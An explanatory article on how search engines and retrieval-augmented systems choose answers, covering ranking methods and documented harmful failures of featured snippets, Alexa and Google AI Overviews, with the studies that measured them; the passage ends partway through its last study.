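# Relevance and harm avoidance in choosing answers: search snippets, reranking and retrieval-augmented generation

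## How does a search or question-answering system choose its answer?

Answer selection is the step in which a search engine, voice assistant or chatbot chooses one or a few passages from many candidates to show as the answer or pass to a language model. The best-known example is the featured snippet, a passage that Google quotes from one web page in a box above the ordinary results. A newer one is the AI Overview, an AI-written summary of several pages that Google shows in the same position. Both depend heavily on relevance, meaning how well a passage matches what the user asked. But a passage can match the question perfectly and still be false or dangerous to follow. A designer's options for addressing this depend on how the system selects passages.

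### From the index to the answer

When someone types "how to treat a burn at home", the search engine looks through an index, a stored and organised record of pages its software has already collected, rather than the live web. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages and other items, according to the company's guide to its ranking systems. An exact model would be too slow to examine all of them in a fraction of a second, so large systems split the work. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a near-universal design in which a slower, more exact model reorders the results of a fast, rough search.

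The query and the whole index go into the first search, and a few hundred or a few thousand candidates come out. The classic method is BM25, a formula that scores a document D by the words it shares with the query Q:

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q\cap D}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and engineers set the constants $k_1$ and $b$. The factor IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It equals $\log\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ the number that contain the word. If "burn" occurs in 1,000 of a million passages and "home" in 100,000, their weights are about 6.9 and 2.2, so a match on "burn" counts roughly three times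 as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two and about 2 for ten. Words outside the query add nothing, so "put ice on the burn" and "never put ice on the burn" get almost the same score for this query, differing only because "never" makes the second passage slightly longer.

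BM25 also misses a good passage that uses the word "scald" throughout. Embeddings address this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One network encodes the query and another encodes the documents. The system then compares the query's embedding with each document's by their inner product and keeps the highest-scoring documents, as *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. Document embeddings do not depend on the query, so engineers can compute them in advance, which makes the method fast enough for a first search. Many systems run both methods. The pipeline in *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026), which searches papers about an amoeba, merges the BM25 and embedding candidates into one pool.

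The reranker takes the query and this pool of candidates and puts the candidates in a new order. It is usually a cross-encoder, which joins the query and one candidate into a single text and returns a relevance score. This lets the network relate every word of the question to every word of the passage. Because it must repeat the process for every pair, nobody runs it over the whole index. Many cross-encoders also accept only short texts, around 512 word-pieces for the widely used BERT. As Xu and colleagues explain, engineers therefore cut long pages into passages and score each one separately; an influential variant gives the page the score of its best passage. This cutting matters for safety because a heading such as "What not to do" can end up in one passage and the list beneath it in the next, and the reranker then scores the list without its heading.

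For an answer box, the system selects one passage from the top results in this ranking. Google's help page on featured snippets says that it chooses passages by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are, but doesn't describe the method. *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search* (2019) examined about 163,000 of these boxes and found that the vast majority quoted sites from the first ten results. About 70% were plain paragraphs, and most of the others were lists.

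In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the question along with several top passages and writes a new answer. Google's AI Overviews work this way, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), which examined Google's systems in an antitrust case. The court found that giving language models search results reduces the number of false statements they invent. It also cited testimony that such products treat search results as fact, so that the quality of the answer depends directly on the quality of the retrieval. Google supplies its Gemini models with results from FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than full Search and, the court found, returns lower-quality results.

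### What a relevance label records

A ranker learns its idea of relevance from examples in which someone has marked which passages suit which query. For embedding models, a common training formula is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{f(Q,D^+)}}{e^{f(Q,D^+)}+\sum_j e^{f(Q,D_j^-)}}$$

where $f$ is the model's score, $D^+$ is a passage marked as relevant and the $D_j^-$ are other passages that serve as wrong answers. Training makes $\mathcal{L}$ small, and $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the marked passage scores far above the rest. The formula contains nothing else. If the marks are silent about harm, so is the training.

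Many research rankers are trained on the dataset described in *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), which was built from about a million questions that people had asked Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each question, human editors saw around ten passages that Bing had retrieved, wrote an answer using only those passages, and marked the ones they had used. The editors sometimes found this hard, especially in fields they did not know. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) points out that they only had to identify a passage containing an answer, not the best source. A mark therefore shows that a non-specialist could write an answer from the passage, but not that a doctor would have agreed with that answer.

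Evaluation uses finer grades, but these also measure only how well a passage answers the query. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, assessors grade passages from 0 to 3. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a 3 goes to a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 to one whose answer is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 to one that is related but does not answer the query, and a 0 to an unrelated one. Assessors apply the scale strictly. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that in past pools, 64% of passages got a 0 and only 6% a 3, although most shared words with the query. Yet the harmful advice "To treat a burn at home, spread butter on it" could still get a 3 under these definitions, because it is dedicated to the query and contains an exact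 answer.

Some labelling methods also consider how trustworthy a passage is. *UMBRELA* (2024) includes this in its instructions to a language model that assigns the grades in place of human assessors. However, the definitions of the four grades are unchanged, and the model can judge trustworthiness only from the passage itself. Commercial search engines use additional signals. The court describes a Google ranking model trained on search logs and human raters' scores, and a signal called PageRank, which estimates a page's authority from the links pointing to it. Google's guide lists other systems that raise authoritative pages and demote poor ones. These signals do protect against quack websites, but they mostly assess pages and sites, and a reputable page can still yield a dangerous passage.

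### Three kinds of hazard

A passage can match the burn question well and still be a bad answer, for different reasons, as three invented examples show. "Spread butter on the burn to draw out the heat" is false advice. "Hold ice against the burn" was sound on its original page, in a list headed "Never do these things", but became dangerous when software quoted it without the heading. "Take ibuprofen for the pain" is accurate and suits most adults, but is dangerous for a reader with a stomach ulcer.

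The butter passage helps no reader, so removing it loses almost nothing, but recognising it is difficult because that takes evidence from outside the passage. The ice passage probably comes from a hospital or a first-aid charity, so a system that favours reputable sources will rank it higher. Deleting that page would remove a good warning, so it is better to quote more of it, including the heading. The ibuprofen passage needs no correction. Removing it would deprive most readers of useful advice to protect a few, and the deciding fact, the ulcer, appears in neither the passage nor the query.

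The safety of chatbot advice often depends on who is reading it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model rated the safety of the responses twice, first in isolation and then alongside what the same user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that looked safe in isolation were rated unsafe once this history was included. One of their examples is fasting, which carries little risk for a healthy adult but serious risk for someone with an eating disorder. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had found the same pattern with invented user profiles. Identical advice scored 5 out of 7 for a generic user and 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable ones, and the gap did not fully close even when the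 prompts included details that users said they would disclose.

Both studies used language models as judges, so the exact figures depend on the judge, and neither tested search engines. The problem is likely to be worse in search, because a six-word query contains less information about the reader than a conversation does. A harm score estimates the probability that showing a passage for a given query leads to harm. With so little information about the reader, it can only be an average over everyone who might type that query.

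### One answer or ten links

In an ordinary list of results, the butter passage would appear beside nine others, and a reader would probably find advice to use cool running water in several of them. A reader who sees the disagreement has a reason to check. Someone given a single answer loses that reason, especially when a voice assistant reads out one passage and stops.

On a screen, the links are still there below the box, so the added risk depends on whether people look at them. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 261 participants, who each answered one of three medical questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw ten ordinary links. Another saw the same kind of page with an AI overview on top, which the researchers had designed to give a wrong answer. The share who looked at any search result was 85.2% with links alone and 64.2%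 with the overview, so more than a third of the overview group never looked at a source that could have corrected the error. These were paid participants in a task of about seven minutes, and people with a real medical problem may take more care. A list of links can also mislead readers, because they give most of their attention to whatever ranks first.

For a related reason, Google sets stricter rules for special features, such as snippets, than for web results. It acknowledges in its explanation of its content policies that people may find information more credible when it appears in a special feature. Google removes a snippet that breaks the rules, but the page stays in the ordinary listings, as its *How we keep Search relevant and useful* explains.

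### Where safety can enter

That policy is a filter, a rule that removes a passage from the candidates however relevant it is. A reranker can instead keep the passage but rank it lower, by weighing a harm score against the relevance score. A joint objective scores the ranker on both relevance and safety during training. The remaining option is abstention, in which the system shows no direct answer, or only links or a referral, because no candidate is safe enough.

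Standard training data do little to teach a system when not to answer. MS MARCO's editors could mark a question as having no answer in the passages they saw, but *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (2022) notes that the ranking task discards those questions. A ranker trained on that task therefore gets no examples in which every candidate is a bad choice.

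## What went wrong in featured snippets and voice answers?

Google introduced featured snippets in 2014, and its smart speakers read the same kind of passage aloud. Since then, journalists, researchers and users have documented many bad answers. Some quoted falsehoods. Others left out the words that showed a passage was a warning, or gave correct information to someone it did not fit. The companies usually fixed individual answers once they attracted attention, but the more general remedies Google added later would not have caught several of these failures.

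### False answers and loaded questions

In March 2017 Rory Cellan-Jones, then the BBC's technology correspondent, posted a video of a Google Home speaker answering the question "Is Obama planning a coup?" The speaker read out a passage from a conspiracy website suggesting that Barack Obama might be planning a communist takeover at the end of his term in 2016. Obama had left office six weeks earlier, so the passage was out of date as well as false. In the same week The Outline, an online magazine, reported on a snippet that listed several US presidents as members of the Ku Klux Klan, a claim for which historians have no good evidence.

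Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines and later joined Google, called this the "one true answer" problem. Conspiracy websites had always appeared in Google's results, but now Google was picking one of their claims and presenting it as the answer. Google replied that software matches snippets to search terms automatically, and that the company removes bad snippets when it learns of them. In April 2017, Google gave users a more detailed form for reporting them.

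Some questions have no correct answer. In 2021 people who asked Google "What is the ugliest language in India?" got a snippet naming Kannada, the main language of the state of Karnataka. Google apologised after politicians there objected. The question presupposes that some language is the ugliest. In UW News' *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, explains that in ordinary conversation anyone who does not challenge a presupposition implicitly accepts it. A person could challenge this one by asking "What do you mean?", but an answer box can't. The software looks for a passage that fits the question, and the passages that fit best come from people who share the question's assumption.

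### The seizure snippet

In October 2021 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of the snippet that Google showed for "had a seizure now what". The snippet, taken from a University of Utah health page, told readers, among other things, to hold the person down and put something in the person's mouth. The original page had listed these as things not to do. The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal 'challenge'* (2021) says its reporters confirmed the result in October. When they repeated the search on 28 December, Google showed no snippet.

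Both actions can injure people. A person having a seizure cannot swallow their tongue, as Vanderbilt Health's *Safety During a Seizure* explains, and putting an object in their mouth can break their teeth or get the helper bitten. Restraining the person can hurt them and the helper. The search also suggests that the reader is in an emergency, or in the confusion just after one, and has little time to compare sources.

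Google has not explained how the error arose, but its software probably separated the list from its heading. Without the heading, the list looked like a very good answer because it was about seizures, consisted of short instructions and came from a university hospital, whose reputation may have made the error more convincing.

A source's wording can prevent this. The items on Vanderbilt's page include their own negation, such as "Don't try to restrain the person" and "Don't put anything in the person's mouth", so software could extract any one of them without reversing its meaning, whereas the Utah list depended on its heading. But a search engine cannot expect every hospital to write its pages with snippets in mind.

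Users reported other errors around the same time, according to The Verge. One searched for orthostatic hypertension, a rise in blood pressure on standing up, and got results for the opposite condition, orthostatic hypotension. Another posted a snippet with terrible advice on consoling someone who is grieving.

### The penny challenge

On 26 December 2021, a ten-year-old girl who had been doing physical challenges from a PE teacher's YouTube videos said "tell me a challenge to do" to an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs the Alexa voice assistant. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, posted a screenshot of the reply. Alexa said "Here's something I found on the web", named the website ourcommunitynow.com, and repeated its instructions to push a phone charger only halfway into a wall outlet and then "touch a penny to the exposed prongs".

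A coin placed across the live prongs of a half-inserted charger causes a short circuit and risks electric shock and fire. The stunt had spread on TikTok in early 2020, and CNN's *Amazon's Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* (2021) quotes a Utah fire captain who had warned against it in January 2020. Livdahl told the BBC that she was in the room and shouted "No!", according to TechRadar's *Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt*. She added that her daughter was too smart to have tried it.

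The page Alexa quoted was a warning about the challenge. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* traced the quotation to an article headed "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!", and Arab News identified the same page. Alexa's excerpt stopped just before the article said that the sparks are supposed to be cool enough to bring instant internet fame and added, in brackets, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!"

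If Alexa had read out one more sentence of the page, it would have added the one about fame. That would have made the stunt more attractive to a child, and the warning would still have been missing. A rule such as "include one more sentence" does not guarantee that the warning is included, because a writer can put it anywhere, including in the headline.

A longer quotation could have fixed the seizure snippet but not the penny challenge. With its heading restored, the Utah list is sound advice on exactly what the user asked about. The article about the penny challenge would have been a poor answer even if Alexa had read all of it, because the girl wanted a game and the article was a warning to parents. It matched her request because it contained the word "challenge" and a set of instructions introduced by "The challenge is simple". A child was also a predictable user, since the Echo is a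 household device that children often use.

At least two companies' systems contributed to the reply. According to TechRadar, Alexa sends most queries of this kind to Microsoft's search engine Bing. A page does little harm in a list of links if its headline identifies it as a warning, but it can become dangerous when another product reads just one sentence from it aloud.

Amazon's support account replied to Livdahl within hours, at first with a standard apology and a link. By late Monday she reported that the company seemed to have fixed the problem, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). Amazon called Alexa's answer an "error" and told CNN that it would keep developing its systems to prevent similar ones, but did not explain how it happened.

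Tests by journalists suggest that the fix covered more than this one page. On 28 December The Verge asked Alexa for a challenge from the web and got either no response or one of a very small set of replies. 9to5Mac got a dictionary definition of "challenge" and a suggestion to try a Fortnite game. These replies are harmless, but they would have been little use to a ten-year-old looking for something to do. According to Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug*, the article seems to have disappeared from the website afterwards, which would mean that parents lost a correct warning because Alexa had misquoted it.

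### True statements that mislead

Sarah Presch, who works in search marketing, found a less dramatic version of the same problem. In an investigation that the BBC reported in 2024, she searched Google for pairs of opposite phrases and compared the snippets. For "link between coffee and hypertension", Google quoted a passage from an article by the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, about how caffeine can cause a short but sharp rise in blood pressure. For "no link between coffee and hypertension", it quoted a sentence from the same article about caffeine having no long-term effect on blood pressure.

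The two statements are compatible, because one concerns the hours after a cup of coffee and the other concerns years of drinking it. Someone with high blood pressure needs both, but each search returned only the statement that agreed with its wording. A worried reader and a reader hoping for reassurance would both have come away more confident, each with a respected hospital as the source. A reader who ran only one of the searches could not have noticed anything wrong.

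Chirag Shah, an information scientist interviewed alongside Bender by UW News, says that people who set out to do their own research tend to type in keywords and click on whatever confirms their biases, and that search systems do little to help them do better. A snippet shortens this process because the reader does not have to choose a result to click.

Bender's own example is of information that was accurate but wrong for the person who needed it. In March 2020, a friend with a medical problem was afraid of catching COVID-19 in an emergency room. Bender searched for a 24-hour nurse line, saw a snippet with a number for her own university, trusted it and passed it on. But the friend's medical plan did not cover that service, and after a long wait on hold, the friend reached a nurse who could not help. Bender points out that a person might have told her the answer depended on other things,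 and that a page of plain links would have made the different plans easy to see.

The harm here was a delay. The passage contained nothing false and had lost no important context, so better fact-checking would not have prevented it. The right answer depended on the friend's insurance, which Bender's query did not mention.

### How readers respond to a wrong answer

These incidents became public because someone noticed the answer was absurd or dangerous. Two experiments tested what happens when people don't already know the right answer.

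Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, studied ordinary lists of links. They asked 60 participants whether each of ten treatments helps with a particular condition, does not help, or has inconclusive evidence. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize the medical evidence. Participants saw no search results for some questions, and for the others they saw a page of results that were either mostly correct or mostly incorrect.

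Participants answered correctly 43% of the time without any search results, 65% with mostly correct results, and 23% with mostly incorrect results. Seeing mostly incorrect results therefore left people about 20 percentage points worse off than seeing none. Those results still included a few correct ones, so having a better source somewhere on the page is not enough to protect readers.

A featured snippet concentrates this influence in a single passage. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, tested the effect with 96 adults in the United Kingdom. They first asked 28 other people about ten treatments and kept four questions on which most of them were unsure:

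- Do antioxidants help with female subfertility? (They do not.)
- Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? (They do.)
- Does melatonin help with jet lag? (It does.)
- Does traction help with low back pain? (It does not.)

Between 54% and 61% of the 28 had answered "unsure" to each of these. The correct answers again came from Cochrane reviews.

Every participant in the main experiment answered all four questions, each with a different kind of results page. One page had ten ordinary results. The other three had nine ordinary results below a featured snippet, which gave a correct answer, an incorrect answer, or an answer that contradicted what the participant had just said they believed. The researchers varied which question went with which page across participants, so that no single question could explain the findings. Participants stated their belief and confidence before and after seeing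 each page, and rated each result's credibility on an 11-point scale.

The researchers took care to make the false snippets plausible. A language model trained to answer questions extracted passages from real web pages, and the researchers picked two correct and two incorrect ones for each question. Four judges then rated how useful each passage would be as an answer. The researchers used the highest-rated correct passage and the highest-rated incorrect one, much as an answer box selects the passage that best answers the question.

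Participants tended to overestimate the credibility of the snippets, which often changed their minds, especially when they had been uncertain. Correct snippets led to more accurate decisions, while incorrect and contradicting ones led to more harmful outcomes. Of the 96 participants, 90 said they already knew about featured snippets. On average, they agreed slightly that they trust the information in them (4.57 on a scale from 1 to 7).

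The design may understate the effect because participants had to rate every result on the page, so they gave some attention to all nine links below the box. Earlier studies that Bink and colleagues review found that people spend less time searching when a snippet is present, even when the snippet contains poor information. The design may also overstate the effect, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which most people have no firm opinion. Snippets probably influence people less when they already know the answer, though people rarely look up medical questions they can already answer.

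### Google's remedies

Google takes down snippets that break its rules and runs systems meant to keep them from appearing at all. The rules cover dangerous, deceptive, harassing and hateful content, manipulated media and medical content, among other things. Users can report a snippet through a feedback link beneath it. If a website has many snippets that break the rules, Google stops showing any from that site.

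The penalty for websites makes sense for a conspiracy site, which is likely to produce more bad snippets, but it fits the seizure case badly. The University of Utah had published correct advice, and Google's software excerpted it wrongly. Penalizing the site would have removed a good source without fixing how the software made excerpts.

In August 2022 Google announced a more general change, which uses a language model called MUM to check the few words that some snippets display in large type above the quoted passage. For a search on how long sunlight takes to reach the earth, for example, these words are "8 and ⅓ minutes". Google checks whether other high-quality pages give the same fact, even if they phrase it differently. The company reported that the highlighted words had become meaningfully better and more helpful, but gave no figures.

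Google uses the check for the highlighted words and not for ranking pages, according to Search Engine Land's *Google steps up featured snippets with MUM*. The check does not guarantee that a snippet is factual. It works well when there is something short to compare, such as a number or a name, but a list of seven instructions is much harder to check this way.

The same announcement covered questions that rest on a false premise. Google's example was "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", which had produced a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death. The snippet was accurate, but showing it as the answer implied that Snoopy had killed him. After Google trained its systems further, they showed 40% fewer snippets for such queries. Google described these searches as uncommon but did not publish how many there are.

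Google also extended its content advisories, notices that appear above the results when its systems assign low confidence to the results as a whole. The user still sees all the links below the notice. The advisories help where the web has little good information on a subject, but it has plenty about seizures and coffee.

The table below applies these remedies to the failures described above. Google's checks did not cover Alexa, so the row on the penny challenge considers what they would have done with that passage. The judgements are inferred from Google's descriptions, since the company has not published tests on these cases.

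| Failure | Rules and removal | Consensus check on highlighted words | False-premise detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama "coup" | Yes, once someone reports it | Probably, because good sources do not support the claim | Doubtful, because the query asks whether there is a plot and does not assume one |
| "Ugliest language" | Yes, once someone reports it | Probably, because good sources do not name one | Yes |
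| Seizure list | Yes, once someone reports it | Uncertain, because good pages mention the same actions in order to forbid them | No |
| Penny challenge | Possibly before anyone hears it, because the danger is visible in the text | No, because news reports agree on what the stunt involves | No |
| Coffee and blood pressure | No, because neither statement breaks a rule | No, because good sources support both statements | Doubtful, because each query is partly right |
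| Nurse line | No | No, because the number was correct | No |

The consensus check works best against the conspiracy website, where the passage makes a claim that reliable sources do not. It is much weaker on warnings. Hospitals everywhere warn against holding a person down during a seizure. A system that looked for the phrase and missed the "don't" would find wide agreement and approve the snippet. MUM may be able to tell a warning from a recommendation, but Google has not shown that it does so reliably.

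Removal can deal with almost any kind of error, but only after someone notices it. The answer about Obama was ridiculous, and Livdahl recognised at once that the penny challenge was dangerous. Google will therefore tend to receive reports of errors that readers can see for themselves. Someone who follows bad advice because it sounds sensible has no reason to click on "Feedback". Presch found the coffee snippets only because she searched for both versions of the question and compared the answers, which few people looking for medical advice would think to do.

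## Do AI-written search summaries avoid the problem?

AI summaries avoid some of the failures of featured snippets, but they make mistakes that snippets cannot. A language model writes an AI Overview from several pages, so it can restore context that a single quoted passage would lose. For example, it could present the list in the seizure snippet as things not to do, or explain both the short-term and long-term effects of coffee on blood pressure. But the model also leaves things out, and it can combine statements that do not belong together.

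Google sometimes shows an AI Overview and a featured snippet on the same results page. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared the two for searches about pregnancy and baby care in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. For "can pregnant women eat ice cream?", the snippet suggested enjoying it like other sugary treats. The overview added two safety conditions, that the milk should be pasteurised and that there should be no raw eggs. For "what side should pregnant women sleep on?", both recommended the left side, but the snippet was more informative because it gave much more weight to the risks of other positions, including stillbirth.

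An overview can be wrong because the search system supplied a bad page and the model repeated it, or because the model misreported sound pages. Reading the cited pages usually shows which happened. Better ranking can fix only the first problem, and a model that follows its sources more closely will still repeat their errors.

### Bad sources, accurately summarised

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users were sharing overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about these errors, traced the advice on rocks to satire that a geological software provider had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and almost no pages discussed it seriously, so the satire was one of the few matches. The glue advice came from a discussion forum.

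Google responded by limiting the use of satire and user posts in overviews, and by showing overviews for fewer kinds of query. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure suggests that obscene or plainly dangerous text is rare, but an overview can be wrong without breaking a policy. Google's only claim about accuracy was that overviews did about as well as featured snippets in its tests.

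Limiting satire does not help when a bad source looks serious. The mental health charity Mind found that overviews regularly promoted very low-calorie diets to people with eating disorders. One recommended eating a single 500-calorie meal on some days. Mind blamed the large amount of poor nutrition content online. Mind's example appears in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, which British health charities compiled in May 2025 with input from nearly 70 organisations.

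Similar problems were still appearing in late 2026. Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, tested overviews in France, where Google had introduced them in July. In one of his tests, all 24 overviews recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne without any warning. The Paris hospital authority removed Perronne as a head of department in 2020, and 24 learned societies reject the theory of chronic Lyme disease he defends. This was one writer's informal test, but 24 out of 24 is unlikely to be chance. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, researchers in Australia, also reported in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) that the summaries can support false beliefs.

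### Good sources, badly summarised

The charities also found errors that probably arose when the overviews were written. One overview gave the length of a manic episode as a week, but an episode must last *at least* a week to count as mania. Mind worried that leaving out "at least" could lead people to avoid seeking help. Another overview presented primary and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages of one illness, when they are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The MS Society found this error only by chance and corrected it by publishing a page that answered the exact question.

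A third example could not have occurred in a snippet, because a snippet only quotes text that is already on a page. The Lullaby Trust, a charity that gives advice on safe sleep for babies, found an overview with the claim that it had collaborated on a baby bed with a company called Purflo. The charity has never worked with Purflo, and it could not find the claim on either organisation's website or anywhere else online.

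A summary that combines sources can mislead even if each sentence has a source. *Invisible prescribers* (BMJ, 2025) describes an overview on dental care that mixed unproven wellness claims with sound advice on oral hygiene, which made the claims look more credible. In a list of links, a reader can see that one page belongs to a hospital and another to a shop. A paragraph in one voice makes that difference much harder to notice, even with links beside it.

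An answer can be bad for a particular reader regardless of its sources. For the search "I'm being spied on", overviews focused on identifying the spy and taking the matter seriously. That is reasonable advice for someone whose former partner has put a tracker on their phone, but the same query could come from someone experiencing psychosis, and Mind warned that the advice may encourage a delusion.

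### The Guardian investigation

In January 2026 a Guardian investigation into health advice in AI Overviews found one that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists called this advice the opposite of what is normally recommended and thought it could increase patients' risk of dying.

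Advice to avoid fatty food is dangerous because many people with pancreatic cancer need high-fat foods to gain or maintain weight, as Pancreatic Cancer UK had explained in the Patient Information Forum report eight months earlier. A patient who loses too much weight may be unable to have treatment, and survival can depend on how quickly treatment begins. The advice sounds like ordinary guidance on healthy eating, so a patient would have little reason to doubt it.

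The Guardian also examined the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The overview listed numbers without accounting enough for the patient's sex, age, ethnicity or country. According to the British Liver Trust, the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of its references were American and one was Indian, and normal ranges there could differ from the British standard by up to a factor of ten.

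The main risk would have remained even if the numbers had been correct. People with serious liver disease can have normal results, and the charity feared that they would compare their numbers with the list and skip a follow-up appointment. The list could also cause needless worry, since 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust also points out that listing the tests in bold makes it easy to miss that the numbers may be for a different test.

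According to Tangermann's *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*, Google first replied that it invests significantly in the quality of overviews, especially on health, and that the vast majority are accurate. It later added that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it.

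On the liver tests, Google and its critics may both be right. A summary can give a reference range that is correct for men and supported by a good website, yet still mislead a woman who does not know that the range is for men. This defence does not work for the pancreatic cancer advice, because the charity objected to the recommendation itself. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model misread a correct page or applied general dietary advice to the wrong patients.

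Google then stopped showing overviews for the liver query and for a close variant, "what is the normal range for liver function tests", as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed. But the shorter queries "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which use the abbreviation for liver function test, still produced overviews. Google said it was reviewing them.

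People ask the same question in many ways, so removing an overview for one wording does not remove the advice. The process was also slow. The British Liver Trust (2026) says it identified the problem in early 2025, about a year before Google acted. The Trust welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question could still produce a misleading overview.

### Pregnancy and baby care

The Guardian and the charities looked for bad answers, so their examples cannot show how common such answers are. Hu and colleagues instead started with a fixed set of questions. They took 1,037 from a public collection of Bing searches, balancing question types such as "how to" and "when". They also added 157 yes-or-no questions, each worded three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?" and the same question with "Is it safe" or "Is it unsafe".

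In April 2025 an automated browser sent all 1,508 queries to Google from a New York address, without logging in. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them and a featured snippet for about a third. Both appeared for 322 queries. The researchers then judged the answers by hand.

Overviews and snippets both did well by the usual standard of relevance. The researchers rated 97% of overviews and 89% of snippets highly relevant, meaning that they addressed every aspect of the question. Only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets contained what the study calls a safeguard.

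A safeguard here meant advice to consult a health professional, whether presented as important or only as an option. Other safety information did not count, so the conditions about pasteurised milk and raw eggs would not qualify by themselves. An answer that gave dangerous advice but ended with "ask your doctor" would still count as having a safeguard. Many questions, such as how long baby acne lasts, have good answers that do not mention a doctor, so a missing safeguard does not by itself make an answer harmful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which queries need a safeguard.

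The safeguards seem to have appeared more often where they were most useful. For the reworded yes-or-no questions, which were mostly about whether something is safe, 13% to 21% of overviews firmly recommended consulting a professional, depending on the wording. For the other question types, the share was never above 9%.

More worryingly, when Google showed both an overview and a snippet for a query, the two were inconsistent about 33% of the time. Most of these conflicts were over numbers. For example, the age at which babies can start eating cereal was around six months in one and by seven or eight months in the other, a difference a parent could reconcile. Another 12% of the pairs differed in less clear-cut ways, such as how serious they made a risk appear.

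Direct contradictions occurred in fewer than 2% of the pairs, but they could be dangerous. For a question about eating feta during pregnancy, the overview warned that it can be unsafe, while the snippet listed feta among safe dairy foods. Feta made from unpasteurised milk can carry *Listeria*, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. Readers would know there was something to check only if they read both boxes.

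Inconsistency rose to 41% when the researchers compared only the text that Google highlights in each box. Highlighting can cause the same problem as the seizure snippet, even when the full answer is correct. In one answer about eating brie in pregnancy, Google highlighted the description of soft cheeses with a white coating but not the advice that readers "should avoid" them, so someone who read only the highlighted text would have missed the warning.

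Overviews appear less likely than snippets to agree with whatever the query suggests, as the snippets did in the coffee searches in the previous section. Hu and colleagues examined 118 sets of questions where all three wordings produced an overview and found no statistically significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer. The result was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08), so a weak effect remains possible. Too few snippets appeared to compare them with overviews.

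The researchers also found 157 overviews that Google had generated but left hidden in the code of results pages. About 16% of the hidden overviews had low relevance, compared with 1% of visible ones, and the hidden overviews often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google evidently checks some overviews after writing them and withholds many bad ones, but the inconsistencies described above were in overviews that it did show.

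The audit covers English-language searches in the United States over two days, and Google has changed the feature since. Hu and colleagues also did not check the answers against medical evidence, so the audit does not show which box was wrong when the two disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Its figures therefore do not give a rate of harmful answers.

### How often summaries depart from their sources

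A larger study measures errors of writing more directly. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent 55,393 trending queries to Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the cited pages. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and found 98 correct.

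The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. The other 11.0% fell into three groups:

- 7.0% did not appear in any cited page.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, for example, but its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.
- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

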